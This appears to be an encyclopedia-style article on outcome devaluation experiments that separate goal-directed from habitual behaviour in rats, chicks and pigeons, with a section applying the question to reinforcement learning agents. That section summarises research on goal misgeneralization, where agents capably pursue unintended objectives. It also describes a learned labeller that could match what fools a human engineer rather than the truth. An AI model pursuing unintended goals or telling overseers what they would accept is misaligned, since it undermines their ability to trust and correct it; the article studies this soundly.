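# Outcome devaluation tests of goal-directed and habitual control in animals and reinforcement learners

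## What separates acting for a goal from acting out of habit?

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal or a person performs an action for the sake of its outcome. An experimenter trains an action that earns some outcome, makes the outcome less attractive, and then checks whether the action declines before the subject can relearn the action's value. Psychologists use the result to tell goal-directed actions from habits. The same question arises for artificial agents that learn from reward, because good performance in training doesn't show what goal, if any, the trained agent has.

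The usual subject is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever. At first the rat presses only occasionally, but it presses more often once each press delivers a food pellet. In the lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses this case to show that the increase in pressing does not establish what kind of process causes it, even though it is natural to say that the rat now presses in order to get food.

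### Two explanations of the same presses

The older explanation is the law of effect. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) argued that this law and a second one, that repetition strengthens a response, are enough to explain all learning. Under the law of effect, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation in which the animal made it, and so more likely when that situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

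In a stimulus-response account, the pellet strengthens the link between the sight of the lever and the press that came just before. The rat keeps no record that presses produce pellets, and it presses again because the lever is there. Thorndike accepted this consequence. He wrote that relief from a difficulty acts "only as a premium to the connection" that brought it, and he denied that the idea of an act's result tends by itself to produce the act.

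According to the rival action-outcome account, the rat presses because it has learned that pressing yields pellets and it wants pellets. Both accounts predict that pressing increases while the pellets keep coming, and both are consistent with it fading some time after they stop. Counting presses during training therefore cannot show which account is correct.

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits. The belief criterion requires that the action depend on knowledge of the causal link between action and outcome. The desire criterion requires that it depend on the outcome's current value to the animal. An action must meet both to count as goal-directed. A rat might want food but press a lever only because the lever triggers pressing, or it might know what the lever does but press it for some other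 reason.

An experimenter can test for the belief by delivering pellets just as often when the rat does not press, so that pressing no longer makes pellets more likely. To test for the desire, the experimenter can make the rat dislike the pellets while the lever is out of reach. A rat that presses for the pellets should then press less as soon as the lever returns, whereas a stimulus-response link would be unchanged because no press has yet had a bad result.

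Goal-directed control requires an animal to store what an action leads to separately from how good the result is. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) makes this the main difference between the two kinds of control. The goal-directed system represents types of outcome independently of their worth, so it can distinguish quenching thirst from filling the stomach. The habit system treats both only as things that strengthen a response. When one food loses its appeal, the goal-directed system can switch at once, while the habit system switches only after the action has led to unrewarding results.

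*GOALIATH*, a 2021 theory of goal-directed behaviour, treats the belief and desire criteria as adding unnecessary theoretical overhead. This objection has some force against the words, which can suggest humanlike thought in rats, but less against the experiments, which require only that behaviour depend on the causal link between action and outcome and on the outcome's value. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 paper, defines goal-directed action by sensitivity to changes in exactly these two things, without mentioning beliefs.

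Habitual and goal-directed processes can also guide the same press. Dickinson reported in 1985 that rats pressed less after the food lost its value, but went on pressing. This puzzles Butterfill because the change in the food should have made no difference to a habit, but should have stopped goal-directed pressing. Butterfill answers that "habitual" properly describes a process that guides an action, not the action itself, and that both processes were guiding this one. So the useful question about a rat, and later about a network, is how far an action depends on the outcome's value.

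### Why apparent purpose is not enough

An observer can't tell whether behaviour is goal-directed just from how well it suits its apparent end, as an experiment with chicks shows. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put forty hungry chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup. For half of them, a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. Running towards the food drove it away, and a chick could reach it only by walking away from it. For the control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further to reach it.

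The controls reached the food on 94% of trials when their whole visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 99% when the cup moved alone. The other chicks reached it on 22% and 35% of trials, respectively, over ten days of ten trials each. Some chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. With the motor off, every group reached the food on at least 96% of trials.

In a farmyard, a chick that runs to its food seems to want the food and to know how to get it. In the runway the same running persisted although it had the opposite effect, which suggests that the sight of the cup drives the approach regardless of what approaching achieves. Hershberger read the result differently. On his theory the chick intends a perception, the cup looming larger, and its muscles serve that intention automatically through a feedback loop, which the reversed runway turned against it. This leaves the chick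 a goal of sorts but no choice of means. On either reading the running does not depend on knowledge of its effect, so it fails the belief criterion. (One chick did learn to sidestep to the right spot without looking at the cup, and failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too early it chased the cup away like the rest.)

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks' successes, on about 30% of trials, might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual stimulus because it reliably signalled food. The experimenters then cancelled the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. The stimulus stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. When the bird stopped pecking, the food came back, so the stimulus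 predicted food again and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in forty trials, and the cycles can go on indefinitely.

This evidence answers the objection better than the evidence from the chicks does, although the published record shows only one pigeon. The pigeon started pecking again just after holding back had brought it food, which is when it would have had the least reason to peck if it pecked because it believed pecking brought food.

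Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution fits an animal's reactions to its usual surroundings, so a reaction without any belief behind it will look rational there. An observer can distinguish such a reaction from an action based on belief only where actions have unusual consequences, and an experimenter generally has to create those conditions. They concede that an animal's failure on such a test is not conclusive, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

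### Reward, outcome and goal in a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple setting that can illustrate the basic terms. An agent starts somewhere in an 8-by-8 maze that contains an object, such as a red cross. The state is the current arrangement of the walls, the cross and the agent. The actions are moves up, down, left and right. The reward is the number that training assigns to each step, here +1 for reaching the cross and −0.1 for any other step. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes, here an image of the maze. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

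In reinforcement learning, value means the total reward an agent can expect from some point onwards. Suppose the agent is three moves from the cross. The direct route brings −0.1, −0.1 and +1, so moving towards the cross has a value of 0.8 in that state. Bumping into a wall first loses another 0.1, so that action has a value of 0.7. These figures leave out the discount that many algorithms apply to later rewards. In psychology, the value of an outcome is instead how much the pellet is worth to the rat now. A stored action value such as 0.8 contains no information about what the agent will get, which could be a cross or a piece of cheese. Shea and colleagues describe the habit system as choosing by stored values of this kind.

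Ordinary speech runs together the reward, the outcome, and what the trained agent pursues. The reward is the +1. The outcome is the event that the action produces, which here is arrival at the cross. The agent, if it pursues anything, might pursue crosses, red objects, or some feature of the mazes that nobody had in mind. With rats, the reward and the outcome are easily confused because people commonly call the pellet itself a reward. With a network, the two can be kept separate, because the training program computes the reward and uses it to adjust the network, which may never receive the number as an input. After training, the policy can run without any reward.

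Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this point, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" without necessarily making the agent value reward. This closely resembles Thorndike's account, in which reward also acts on whatever came before it. But in Turner's example of a robot rewarded for picking up trash, what reward strengthens includes routines for recognizing trash and seeking it out, which are much more than a link from a sight to a movement. An algorithm can follow something like the law of effect during training and still build a policy that is not a set of stimulus-response links.

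Turner also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. This is a separate, empirical claim, and it is less secure for language models because they learn about reward from text before they are trained with it.

### When the wrong thing is learned

A change in surroundings can reveal that an agent is pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

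"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" considers an agent trained to maximize a reward function R, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Some aspect of the environment then changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function, R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

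An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal earns little reward, but so does one that gets stuck in a dead end, which is a failure of capability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two checks for telling these failures apart: whether the policy still does well on levels where the intended goal and the substitute goal call for the same behaviour, and whether it scores well on the substitute goal where the two call for different behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, similarly distinguish an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact.

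More training of the same kind may not prevent the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, and they differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

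Langosco and colleagues also give "appears to optimize" a formal meaning. Write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. They compare two hypotheses about where τ came from:

P(τ | agent) = Σ_R P(τ | R) P(R)

P(τ | device) = Σ_d P(τ | d) P(d)

The agent hypothesis gives the probability that something pursuing an objective R would behave this way, averaged over possible objectives and weighted by their prior probabilities. The device hypothesis does the same for devices d, which are fixed policies with no objective. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

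This requirement is weaker than Heyes and Dickinson's. Behaviour meets it if a goal describes the behaviour well, even if the behaviour would not change when the supposed goal lost its value. A network that had only learned a very general tendency to head up and to the right could meet the definition but fail the desire criterion.

Thorndike named that possibility too, in his law of assimilation or analogy, by which a new situation may call up whatever response the animal has connected with a similar one. On this account, the agent in the cheese maze makes its old moves because the new mazes look like the old ones. Little else follows except that the moves should lose their coherence as the resemblance fades. Much more follows if the agent wants to reach the corner. It should find a way round when something blocks its usual route, take up new means of getting there if they become available,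 and lose interest if the corner stops being worth reaching. The risks differ as well. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent agent risks accidents, whereas one that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

Brown and Young offer some evidence that the richer description justifies its added complexity. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one and then another, and then tested them in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 shape-and-colour combinations. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, so that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents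 to have consistent preferences among objects they had never seen together.

Approach tendencies of different strengths would also produce this ranking. Brown and Young found that the agents' choices followed the training object's shape more than its colour, and Hershberger's chicks were also drawn to some sights more than others. A single score, like a stored action value, does not separate what an object is from how much it is worth. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to lower the worth of one object without retraining the agent's approach to it, and see whether the agent's choices change.

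## What did the latent learning experiments show?

An experimenter can raise the value of an outcome as well as lower it, and psychologists tried raising it first. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run a maze for several days without food at the end, then began leaving food there. The rats improved so abruptly that they seemed to have known the way already. Psychologists call this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. Edward Tolman's students ran many such studies at Berkeley, where Blodgett had done his. In his autobiography, which Ritchie (1964) reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman*, Tolman called Blodgett's the original crucial experiments for the view that learning is cognitive.

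### Food on the seventh day, and on the eleventh

Blodgett's maze had six successive choice points. At each one, one path led towards the goal box and the other ended in a blind alley, and doors kept the rat from retracing its path. Each rat made one run a day. A control group found food in the goal box from the first day. A second group found none there for the first six days and ate only in their home cages, about two hours after the run. From the seventh day on, they found food in the goal box. A third group first found food there on the third day.

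Blodgett counted an error each time a rat entered a blind alley. The late-fed groups' errors fell only a little while the goal box was empty. Their errors fell steeply the day after their first meal in the maze, to about the level of the rats that had eaten there from the start.

Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with fourteen choice points, so that a rat guessing at every one would enter about seven blind alleys per run. They also added a group that never found food in the maze. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots running times over 22 days for three groups of hungry rats: one rewarded every day, one never rewarded, and one first rewarded on day 11. By day 12, the last group performed as well as the rats rewarded every day, according to the textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, from Macmillan. Ormrod (2008) adds that it later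 outperformed them, and that both it and the never-rewarded group had improved somewhat without food. That small early improvement became important in the dispute that followed.

### Why one meal should not have been enough

After eating in the maze once, Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats ran it as well as rats that had eaten there eleven times. If reward is what strengthens a response, one feeding should have made them run only about as well as always-fed rats did on their second day.

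Two details make the result even harder to explain if reward simply strengthens whatever came before it. On day 11 the late-fed rat still made many wrong turns on its way to the food, so the meal would have strengthened some errors along with the correct turns. The meal also should not have improved performance throughout the maze at once, because the early turns were much further from the food than the last ones.

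The experiments posed the most trouble for the theory of Clark Hull at Yale, who had built the most exact version of the stimulus-response view. As Leo Postman described it in a 1947 review of the law of effect, all learning in Hull's theory depended on the reduction of a need, such as hunger. The unrewarded runs reduced no hunger, so the animals should have learned almost nothing from them for the food to reveal.

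Edwin Guthrie's theory had the opposite difficulty. He thought that stimuli and responses become linked merely by occurring together, and that a reward only takes the animal out of the situation, which preserves the last thing it did there. The doors in Blodgett's maze also took the rat out of the situation at every choice point. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, points out that rats with and without food should therefore have performed equally well all along, but they did not.

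### Tolman's reading

Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the maze during the unrewarded runs and that food gave them a reason to use what they knew. His conclusion distinguishes learning from performance, because a rat may need reward to run well without needing it to learn where the alleys lead.

Tolman accepted that motivation matters, but in his autobiography he objected to the law of effect's idea that pleasantness is "shot at" the animal "as from a squirt gun" after it arrives. He could not see how a satisfaction that was already over could strengthen the right connections merely because they were the last to have been active.

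Tolman replaced it with a three-part expectation: a rat in a particular place comes to expect that responding to a certain sign with a certain behaviour will lead to a certain goal. Tolman later described animals as carrying "belief-value matrices" from one situation to the next, which comes close to the two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed four decades afterwards. Tolman's own test for purpose was weaker. Following the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, Tolman called behaviour purposive if it persists and is docile, meaning teachable, with respect to some end. Thorndike's cats met that standard because they kept struggling to get out of a puzzle box and got better at it, and an animal made entirely of stimulus-response links would meet it too.

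If Tolman was right, a reward should matter for the information it gives, and some experiments with people were consistent with this. Tolman, Hall and Bretnall gave learners an electric shock for correct responses, and it did not significantly slow their learning. Wallach and Henle had people guess which number went with each word, and told them that this was a test of extrasensory perception in which a correct answer might not be correct later. Their subjects repeated rewarded answers no more often than punished ones. Repetition of rewarded answers rose sharply when the experimenters instead said that correct answers would stay correct. Postman still considered the issue unsettled, because no experimenter can prove that a reward carries no information, or that information is not itself rewarding.

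Tolman's phrase "cognitive map" may not mean what a modern reader would assume. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 paper through later cognitive psychology badly distorts it. Ritchie similarly says that Tolman's terms for an animal's purposes and knowledge named ways of behaving, not events inside the animal. The stronger claim, that rats hold a layout from which they can work out routes they have never taken, rests on other experiments, which have held up poorly. In the best known, from 1946, researchers trained 56 rats to take a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered other paths. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) found that the result replicates poorly and gives little evidence of shortcuts. Latent learning doesn't require such a layout, because a rat that knew only what comes after each turn could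 do everything Blodgett's rats did.

### How the reinforcement theorists replied

The simplest objection was that the supposedly unrewarded runs had included some reward. After each run, an experimenter lifted the rat out of the confining maze and returned it to its home cage, where it was later fed. Leaving the maze might have been a small reward, and entering a blind alley a small punishment, which would explain why the rats improved slightly before any food was put in the maze.

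A small reward should produce only a small habit, though, and the fall in errors was large. Hull's own formula supplied the missing step. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* sets it out as

E = H × D

where H is habit strength, D is drive and E is the resulting tendency to respond. Suppose that after ten days without food the right turn at some choice point has a habit strength of 0.5 and the wrong turn 0.4. (The numbers are only for illustration.) With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by 0.1. Then the rat finds food, and Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed that the sights of the maze now arouse an extra drive for food on top of ordinary hunger. If total drive rises to 3, the tendencies become 1.5 and 1.2, and the difference triples. Hull also assumed that every tendency fluctuates at random from moment to moment, so a difference of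 0.1 would often be reversed and one of 0.3 much less often. Errors fall suddenly although the habits have not changed.

This is a good reply because an experimenter can check two things it requires. The rats must already favour the correct turns slightly before the food appears, and they must not have met food in that maze or a similar one before. The first condition holds, so learning in these mazes was never entirely latent. Philip Jensen reports that when Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the rats' performance showed learning before the food came, and that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

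Hull and his closest ally, Kenneth Spence, also moved closer to Tolman's view. In later versions of his theory, Hull added incentive, the motivating effect of the expected reward, as another multiplier. Spence went further and proposed that habit strength grew with the number of times an animal had made a response, whether or not a reward followed. In his version, food affected how strongly the animal performed the response, which was nearly what Tolman had been saying about performance since 1932. The two sides still disagreed about whether an animal in a maze learned a tendency to turn left at a given point or learned what lay to the left.

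Neither side's theory was well suited to settling this dispute. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Hull wanted to calculate the probability of every response on every trial, and a theory with that many adjustable quantities can be made to fit a surprising result by adding another. Tolman admitted that he had seldom offered anything precise enough to yield a prediction. In *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, Lambert (1956) reports that some investigators doubted whether latent learning followed from Tolman's theory at all. Lambert rebuilt the theory in symbolic logic to show that it followed from at least some versions.

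### The state of the evidence in the 1950s

Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951 and sided with Tolman, but the review's classification of the experiments into four types was useful to both sides. In the first type, which followed Blodgett, rats made a series of unrewarded runs before they were given food. In the second, which followed Buxton and Haney, rats explored freely before food was introduced. In the third, sated rats ran a maze that contained food, and the experimenter later made them hungry. In the fourth, rats that were only thirsty ran past food, or rats that were only hungry ran past water, and the experimenter then switched the need.

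Six years later, Philip Jensen used this classification and found that studies of the first two types agreed reasonably well, with a few exceptions. In most of them, rats that already knew a maze made fewer errors once it held food. Results from the other two types were highly contradictory. For example, Spence and Lippitt ran thirsty rats in a maze with water down one arm and food down the other. When they made the rats hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept going to the side with water. Such failures are a problem for Tolman's account, because a rat that had noted what was in each arm should have switched, but they are not decisive, since a thirsty rat may pay little attention to food.

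Blodgett's design had a weakness that repeating the experiment could not fix. By the time the late-fed rats were first fed in the maze, they differed from the always-fed rats in several ways, including drive level and experience of the maze. Free exploration allows a cleaner comparison, because control rats can spend the same hours exploring a different enclosure.

Jensen used that design to test whether exploration merely makes blind alleys less attractive, because the rats have been stuck in them a few times, without teaching the rats where things are. In the first experiment, with 21 rats, the experimental group explored an ordinary maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, and then outperformed the controls once food was in the maze. In the second, also with 21 rats, the experimental group explored only the correct path, with the blind alleys walled off, and showed no advantage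 in the full maze. The third used 50 rats and a maze of linked hexagons with no blind alleys, and exploration again gave no advantage.

The third result is weaker evidence against the cognitive view than Jensen took it to be, because a map helps a rat less when many routes lead to the food. But the first two results together do suggest that much of the improvement in the standard maze came from learning to avoid dead ends.

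The evidence shows that rats learn more about a maze in runs without food than their errors at the time reveal. It does not show that those runs contained no reward of any kind, or that the rats had learned the maze's layout. Textbooks have claimed more than this. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent claims that the experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that Tolman's map was the only explanation.

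### Shock in one end box

In 1949, Tolman and Henry Gleitman tested what rats know more directly, using a T-maze, which has one choice point and two arms. The arms led to different-looking boxes that held the same food. After the rats had learned both routes, the experimenters placed them in the end boxes without letting them run the maze, and shocked them in one of the two. On their first run afterward, most rats chose the arm leading to the box where they had not been shocked.

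This is already an outcome devaluation test, though Tolman and Gleitman did not use the name, because the rats made their first choice before any turn had led to a shock. Only that first choice is wholly free of new learning, because the rat learns something from each run about where it ends. Arriving in a particular box lost its value, but the food kept its value and the rat could still get it on the other side.

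The reply that drive multiplies habit strength fails here. Both turns had earned the same food, so their habit strengths should have been about equal, and multiplying both by the same drive would have kept them about equal. The shock would not have weakened either habit, because neither turn had led to it.

Hull's followers had another explanation available, which Neal Miller had already used in the 1930s. A rat approaching food begins to make small parts of the eating response early, and Hull supposed that these anticipatory reactions produce sensations that can act as stimuli. If each end box evokes its own reaction, and the sight of each arm comes to evoke a faint version of it, then shock in one box attaches fear to that box's reaction, and the rat feels the fear as soon as it looks down the corresponding arm. This account explains the result, but it relies on an internal event at the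 choice point that represents one particular box and has a different effect once that box becomes unpleasant, which is most of what an expectation does.

### Raising a value and lowering one

John Seward ran roughly the reverse of Tolman and Gleitman's experiment, also in 1949. His rats explored a T-maze with no food in it. Seward then placed them in one end box, where they ate, and afterward they tended to choose the arm that led to it. In both experiments, the rat learns what lies down each arm, the value of one end changes while the rat is away from the choice point, and its next choice shows whether it has combined the new value with what it learned about the arms. Blodgett's design lacks the middle step, because his rats first met the food at the end of a run, when it could also have strengthened the turns they had just made.

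Running speed in a maze with a single goal is also hard to interpret, because food might make a rat more eager in general and shock might make it more reluctant in general. In a maze with two arms, a general change of this kind would not favor either arm, so the rat's choice is more informative than its speed.

The two tests address different questions about reward. Latent learning experiments test whether an animal needs reward in order to learn, which devaluation after ordinary reward training cannot show. A follower of Hull could accept that Tolman and Gleitman's rats knew what was in each box and still argue that the food had produced this learning. Devaluation examines a response that reward has already built up. A rat that used its knowledge of a maze on the twelfth day might, after hundreds of rewarded runs, turn left regardless of what is there. An experiment that ends soon after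 food is introduced would miss this change, but an experimenter can devalue an outcome at any stage of training.

*There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* quotes a 1949 remark by Tolman, who had come to suspect that there was more than one kind of learning. The plus-maze study *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze have different sensitivities to devaluation of expected outcome* (2018) traces later two-process theories back to this dispute. In one of these theories, a rat can head for a place or repeat a turn.

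When run in a maze, neither test shows whether the rat has learned the middle part of Tolman's expectation, the behaviour. A rat that avoids the left arm after a shock has connected the look of that arm with the box beyond it, but it need not know that turning left takes it there. The sight of each arm could simply attract or repel it, much as Hershberger's chicks were drawn to the cup. The T-maze therefore gives good evidence that choice depends on the current value of an outcome, which is the desire criterion, but much weaker evidence that the rat knows what its action leads to, which is the belief criterion. To test knowledge of the action itself, an experimenter has to keep the rat in one place, facing the same things, and let two different movements earn two different foods.

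## How is an outcome devaluation experiment built?

The standard form of the outcome devaluation experiment comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the lever no longer produced anything, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

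### One lever and two foods

The training was brief. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses, which comes to about 500 presses. The leaner schedule helps with the test, because a rat used to pressing several times for nothing will keep pressing for a while after the food stops. (Much longer training can make pressing insensitive to the food's value.)

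The free food made every rat familiar with both foods. In the first experiment, the two foods came on separate days, so a rat might have connected each food with a different kind of session. The second experiment removed this possibility by strictly alternating the foods within each session.

To lower a food's value, the experimenters followed it with an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats feel sick. Over several pairings, the rats came to eat less of the food (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Blaisdell (2017) points out in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that this stage took place away from the training situation. Sickness therefore never followed a press and could not have punished pressing.

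Giving the control rats an aversion too controls for the effects of the illness itself. If only the experimental rats had been sick, they might have pressed less because they were weaker or warier of food in general. In experiments published in 1982, Adams gave the control rats only harmless saline, so the groups differed in whether they had been ill as well as in their liking for the food.

In the last step, a reacquisition test, presses earn food again. Adams and Dickinson used it to confirm that the controls' aversion to the free food was about as strong as the experimental rats' aversion to the earned food. If the controls' aversion had been weaker, that alone might have explained why they pressed more.

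This check is more important when devaluation seems to have no effect. Adams found in 1980 that, in extinction, rats with an aversion to their pellets pressed the lever as much as rats without it. They pressed less once the pellets returned, so the aversion was real and the extinction result needed another explanation.

A researcher can also test for the aversion without delivering food, by counting how often the rat enters the magazine, the recess where food arrives. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion entered the magazine at 39% of their baseline rate during the extinction test, compared with 109% for the other rats. The difference appeared even in rats whose lever pressing was insensitive to devaluation after amphetamine.

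### Why the food stays away during the test

If presses still produced the devalued food during the test, a rat acting purely from habit would press, taste the food, find it unpleasant and press less afterwards, as the law of effect predicts. Nelson notes that lower responding in a rewarded test can reflect either knowledge of the outcome or the punishment of a habit. In an extinction test, presses produce no food, so a difference between the groups has to come from what they learned earlier.

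The extinction test and the rewarded test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same animals. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much in extinction as rats without one. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that their pressing was goal-directed.

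A drawback of testing in extinction is that the rat also learns during the test that pressing no longer produces the outcome. Both groups learn this, so it doesn't by itself create a difference between them, but it shrinks the difference as pressing declines. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the gap between responding for valued and devalued outcomes is often greatest early in the test, so the number of minutes a researcher analyses can change the conclusion.

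Extinction seems unlikely to erase the knowledge that the experimenter wants to measure. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, cites earlier reports that devaluing an outcome still selectively reduced the response that had earned it after that response had undergone extinction.

### Two actions for two foods

In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the comparison within individual rats. As Blaisdell describes the study, each rat learned to press a lever and to pull a chain. One action always earned sugar solution and the other food pellets. The experimenters then paired one of these foods with a mild toxin. Afterwards the rats performed less of the action that had earned that food, but no less of the other action. This happened whichever food was paired with the toxin.

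As with the two arms of the T-maze, a general loss of motivation cannot explain this selective drop, because a rat that was less hungry or more fearful would have performed both actions less. The only relevant difference between the actions was the food each had earned.

The result also shows that the rats had learned to associate the lever with one food and the chain with the other. The habit system, as Shea and colleagues describe it, would not store these associations, because it uses both sucrose and pellets only to strengthen responses.

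### Illness, satiety and instruction

Illness produces a strong aversion, but establishing it may take several days. Specific satiety is quicker. The experimenter lets the animal eat so much of one food that it temporarily loses interest in that food in particular. The abstract of *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* describes an immediate fall in how much of the food the animal eats and in the actions that gain access to it.

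Balleine and Dickinson used this method in 1998. Their rats pressed one lever for a salt-flavoured solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, both made from the same carbohydrate. The rats then had an hour of free access to one solution just before an extinction test with both levers. They pressed less on the lever that had earned the flavour they had just drunk. Since the solutions differed mainly in flavour, a rat that had learned only that each lever brought calories could not have made this choice.

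Satiety wears off, so an experimenter can test the same rat again with the other food devalued. But the rat learns from the first extinction test, so, as Watson and colleagues point out, the first test contributes more responses than the second. They also suggest that being full, or being fed just before a test, may work like a change of surroundings and bring back goal-directed control. This would be a particular problem for researchers looking for habits, who generally devalue the food with illness instead.

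In human studies, an experimenter can devalue an outcome by telling participants that it no longer counts. For example, if one key earns pictures of coins and another earns pictures of stars, the experimenter might announce that coins are now worth no points. This method is fast and precise, and it requires no toxin. However, participants may take the announcement as an order to stop pressing the coin key. They would then press less because of a new rule about the key, and the experimenter would learn little about whether they had been pressing it because they wanted coins. An instruction that mentions only the outcome, and leaves participants to work out which key to avoid, reduces this risk. Human studies have other difficulties, and devaluation sometimes fails to produce the expected pattern in them.

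### The rat has to taste the change

A person can act on a change in an outcome's value after merely hearing about it, but a rat sometimes has to taste the food again after it has been made unpleasant. Balleine and Dickinson showed this in 1991. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, either immediately after the session or after a delay. They let some of the rats drink sucrose again before the extinction test.

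Balleine and colleagues explain that the experiment was meant to separate two accounts of what illness does. On the first account, the rat learns that sucrose signals coming illness, so one pairing, if it works at all, should be enough to reduce pressing. On the second, the pairing leaves a connection that does not affect the action until the rat next drinks sucrose and finds it disgusting. The rat learns only at that point that sucrose is worth less. In several experiments of this kind, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the pairing. Balleine and Dickinson call this process incentive learning, in which an animal learns an outcome's current value by consuming it.

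Incentive learning also explains the 1981 result. Adams and Dickinson paired the food with illness several times, so their rats encountered the food again after it had first made them sick. Specific satiety provides a similar experience, because the rat eats the food while its appetite for that food declines. Incentive learning is also another reason to withhold the outcome during the test, since a single taste could teach the rat the new value partway through.

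The same thing happens when the animal's hunger changes but the food doesn't. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry.

Balleine tested the effect of increasing hunger in 1992. *Animal emotion* describes how well-fed rats learned to press a lever for novel protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Making them hungry did not change how much they pressed in extinction, when pressing no longer produced food. Rats that had eaten the new food while hungry before the test pressed more, in line with its higher value.

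A hungry rat may not work harder for a food it has never eaten while hungry, because it has not experienced how good the food is in that state. A test that changes an animal's state without letting it sample the outcome can therefore make a goal-directed action look like a habit.

Rescorla got a conflicting result in the early 1990s. Hungry rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain for different foods, and Rescorla then paired one food with illness just once. The rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, even without tasting it again.

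Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might be due to how close the response was to the food. In their earlier studies, a rat had to push open a panel to reach the magazine, and rats pushed the panel less after devaluation whether or not they had tasted the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before the food.

They tested this idea with sixteen thirsty rats that had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to earn sucrose. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after their one session with sucrose. The other half received it six hours later, a delay that had produced no devaluation in earlier work. During that session, the two groups performed each action at similar average rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute. In extinction the next day, every average was below 3.5 times a minute. The immediate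 injection reduced the second action, the one closest to the food, but did not affect the first.

In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then drank sucrose again while the others drank water. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action in the sequence but made no further difference to the action closest to the food. The experiments therefore suggest that a change in value can affect behaviour by two routes, only one of which depends on incentive learning.

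### Could the lever be a signal for food?

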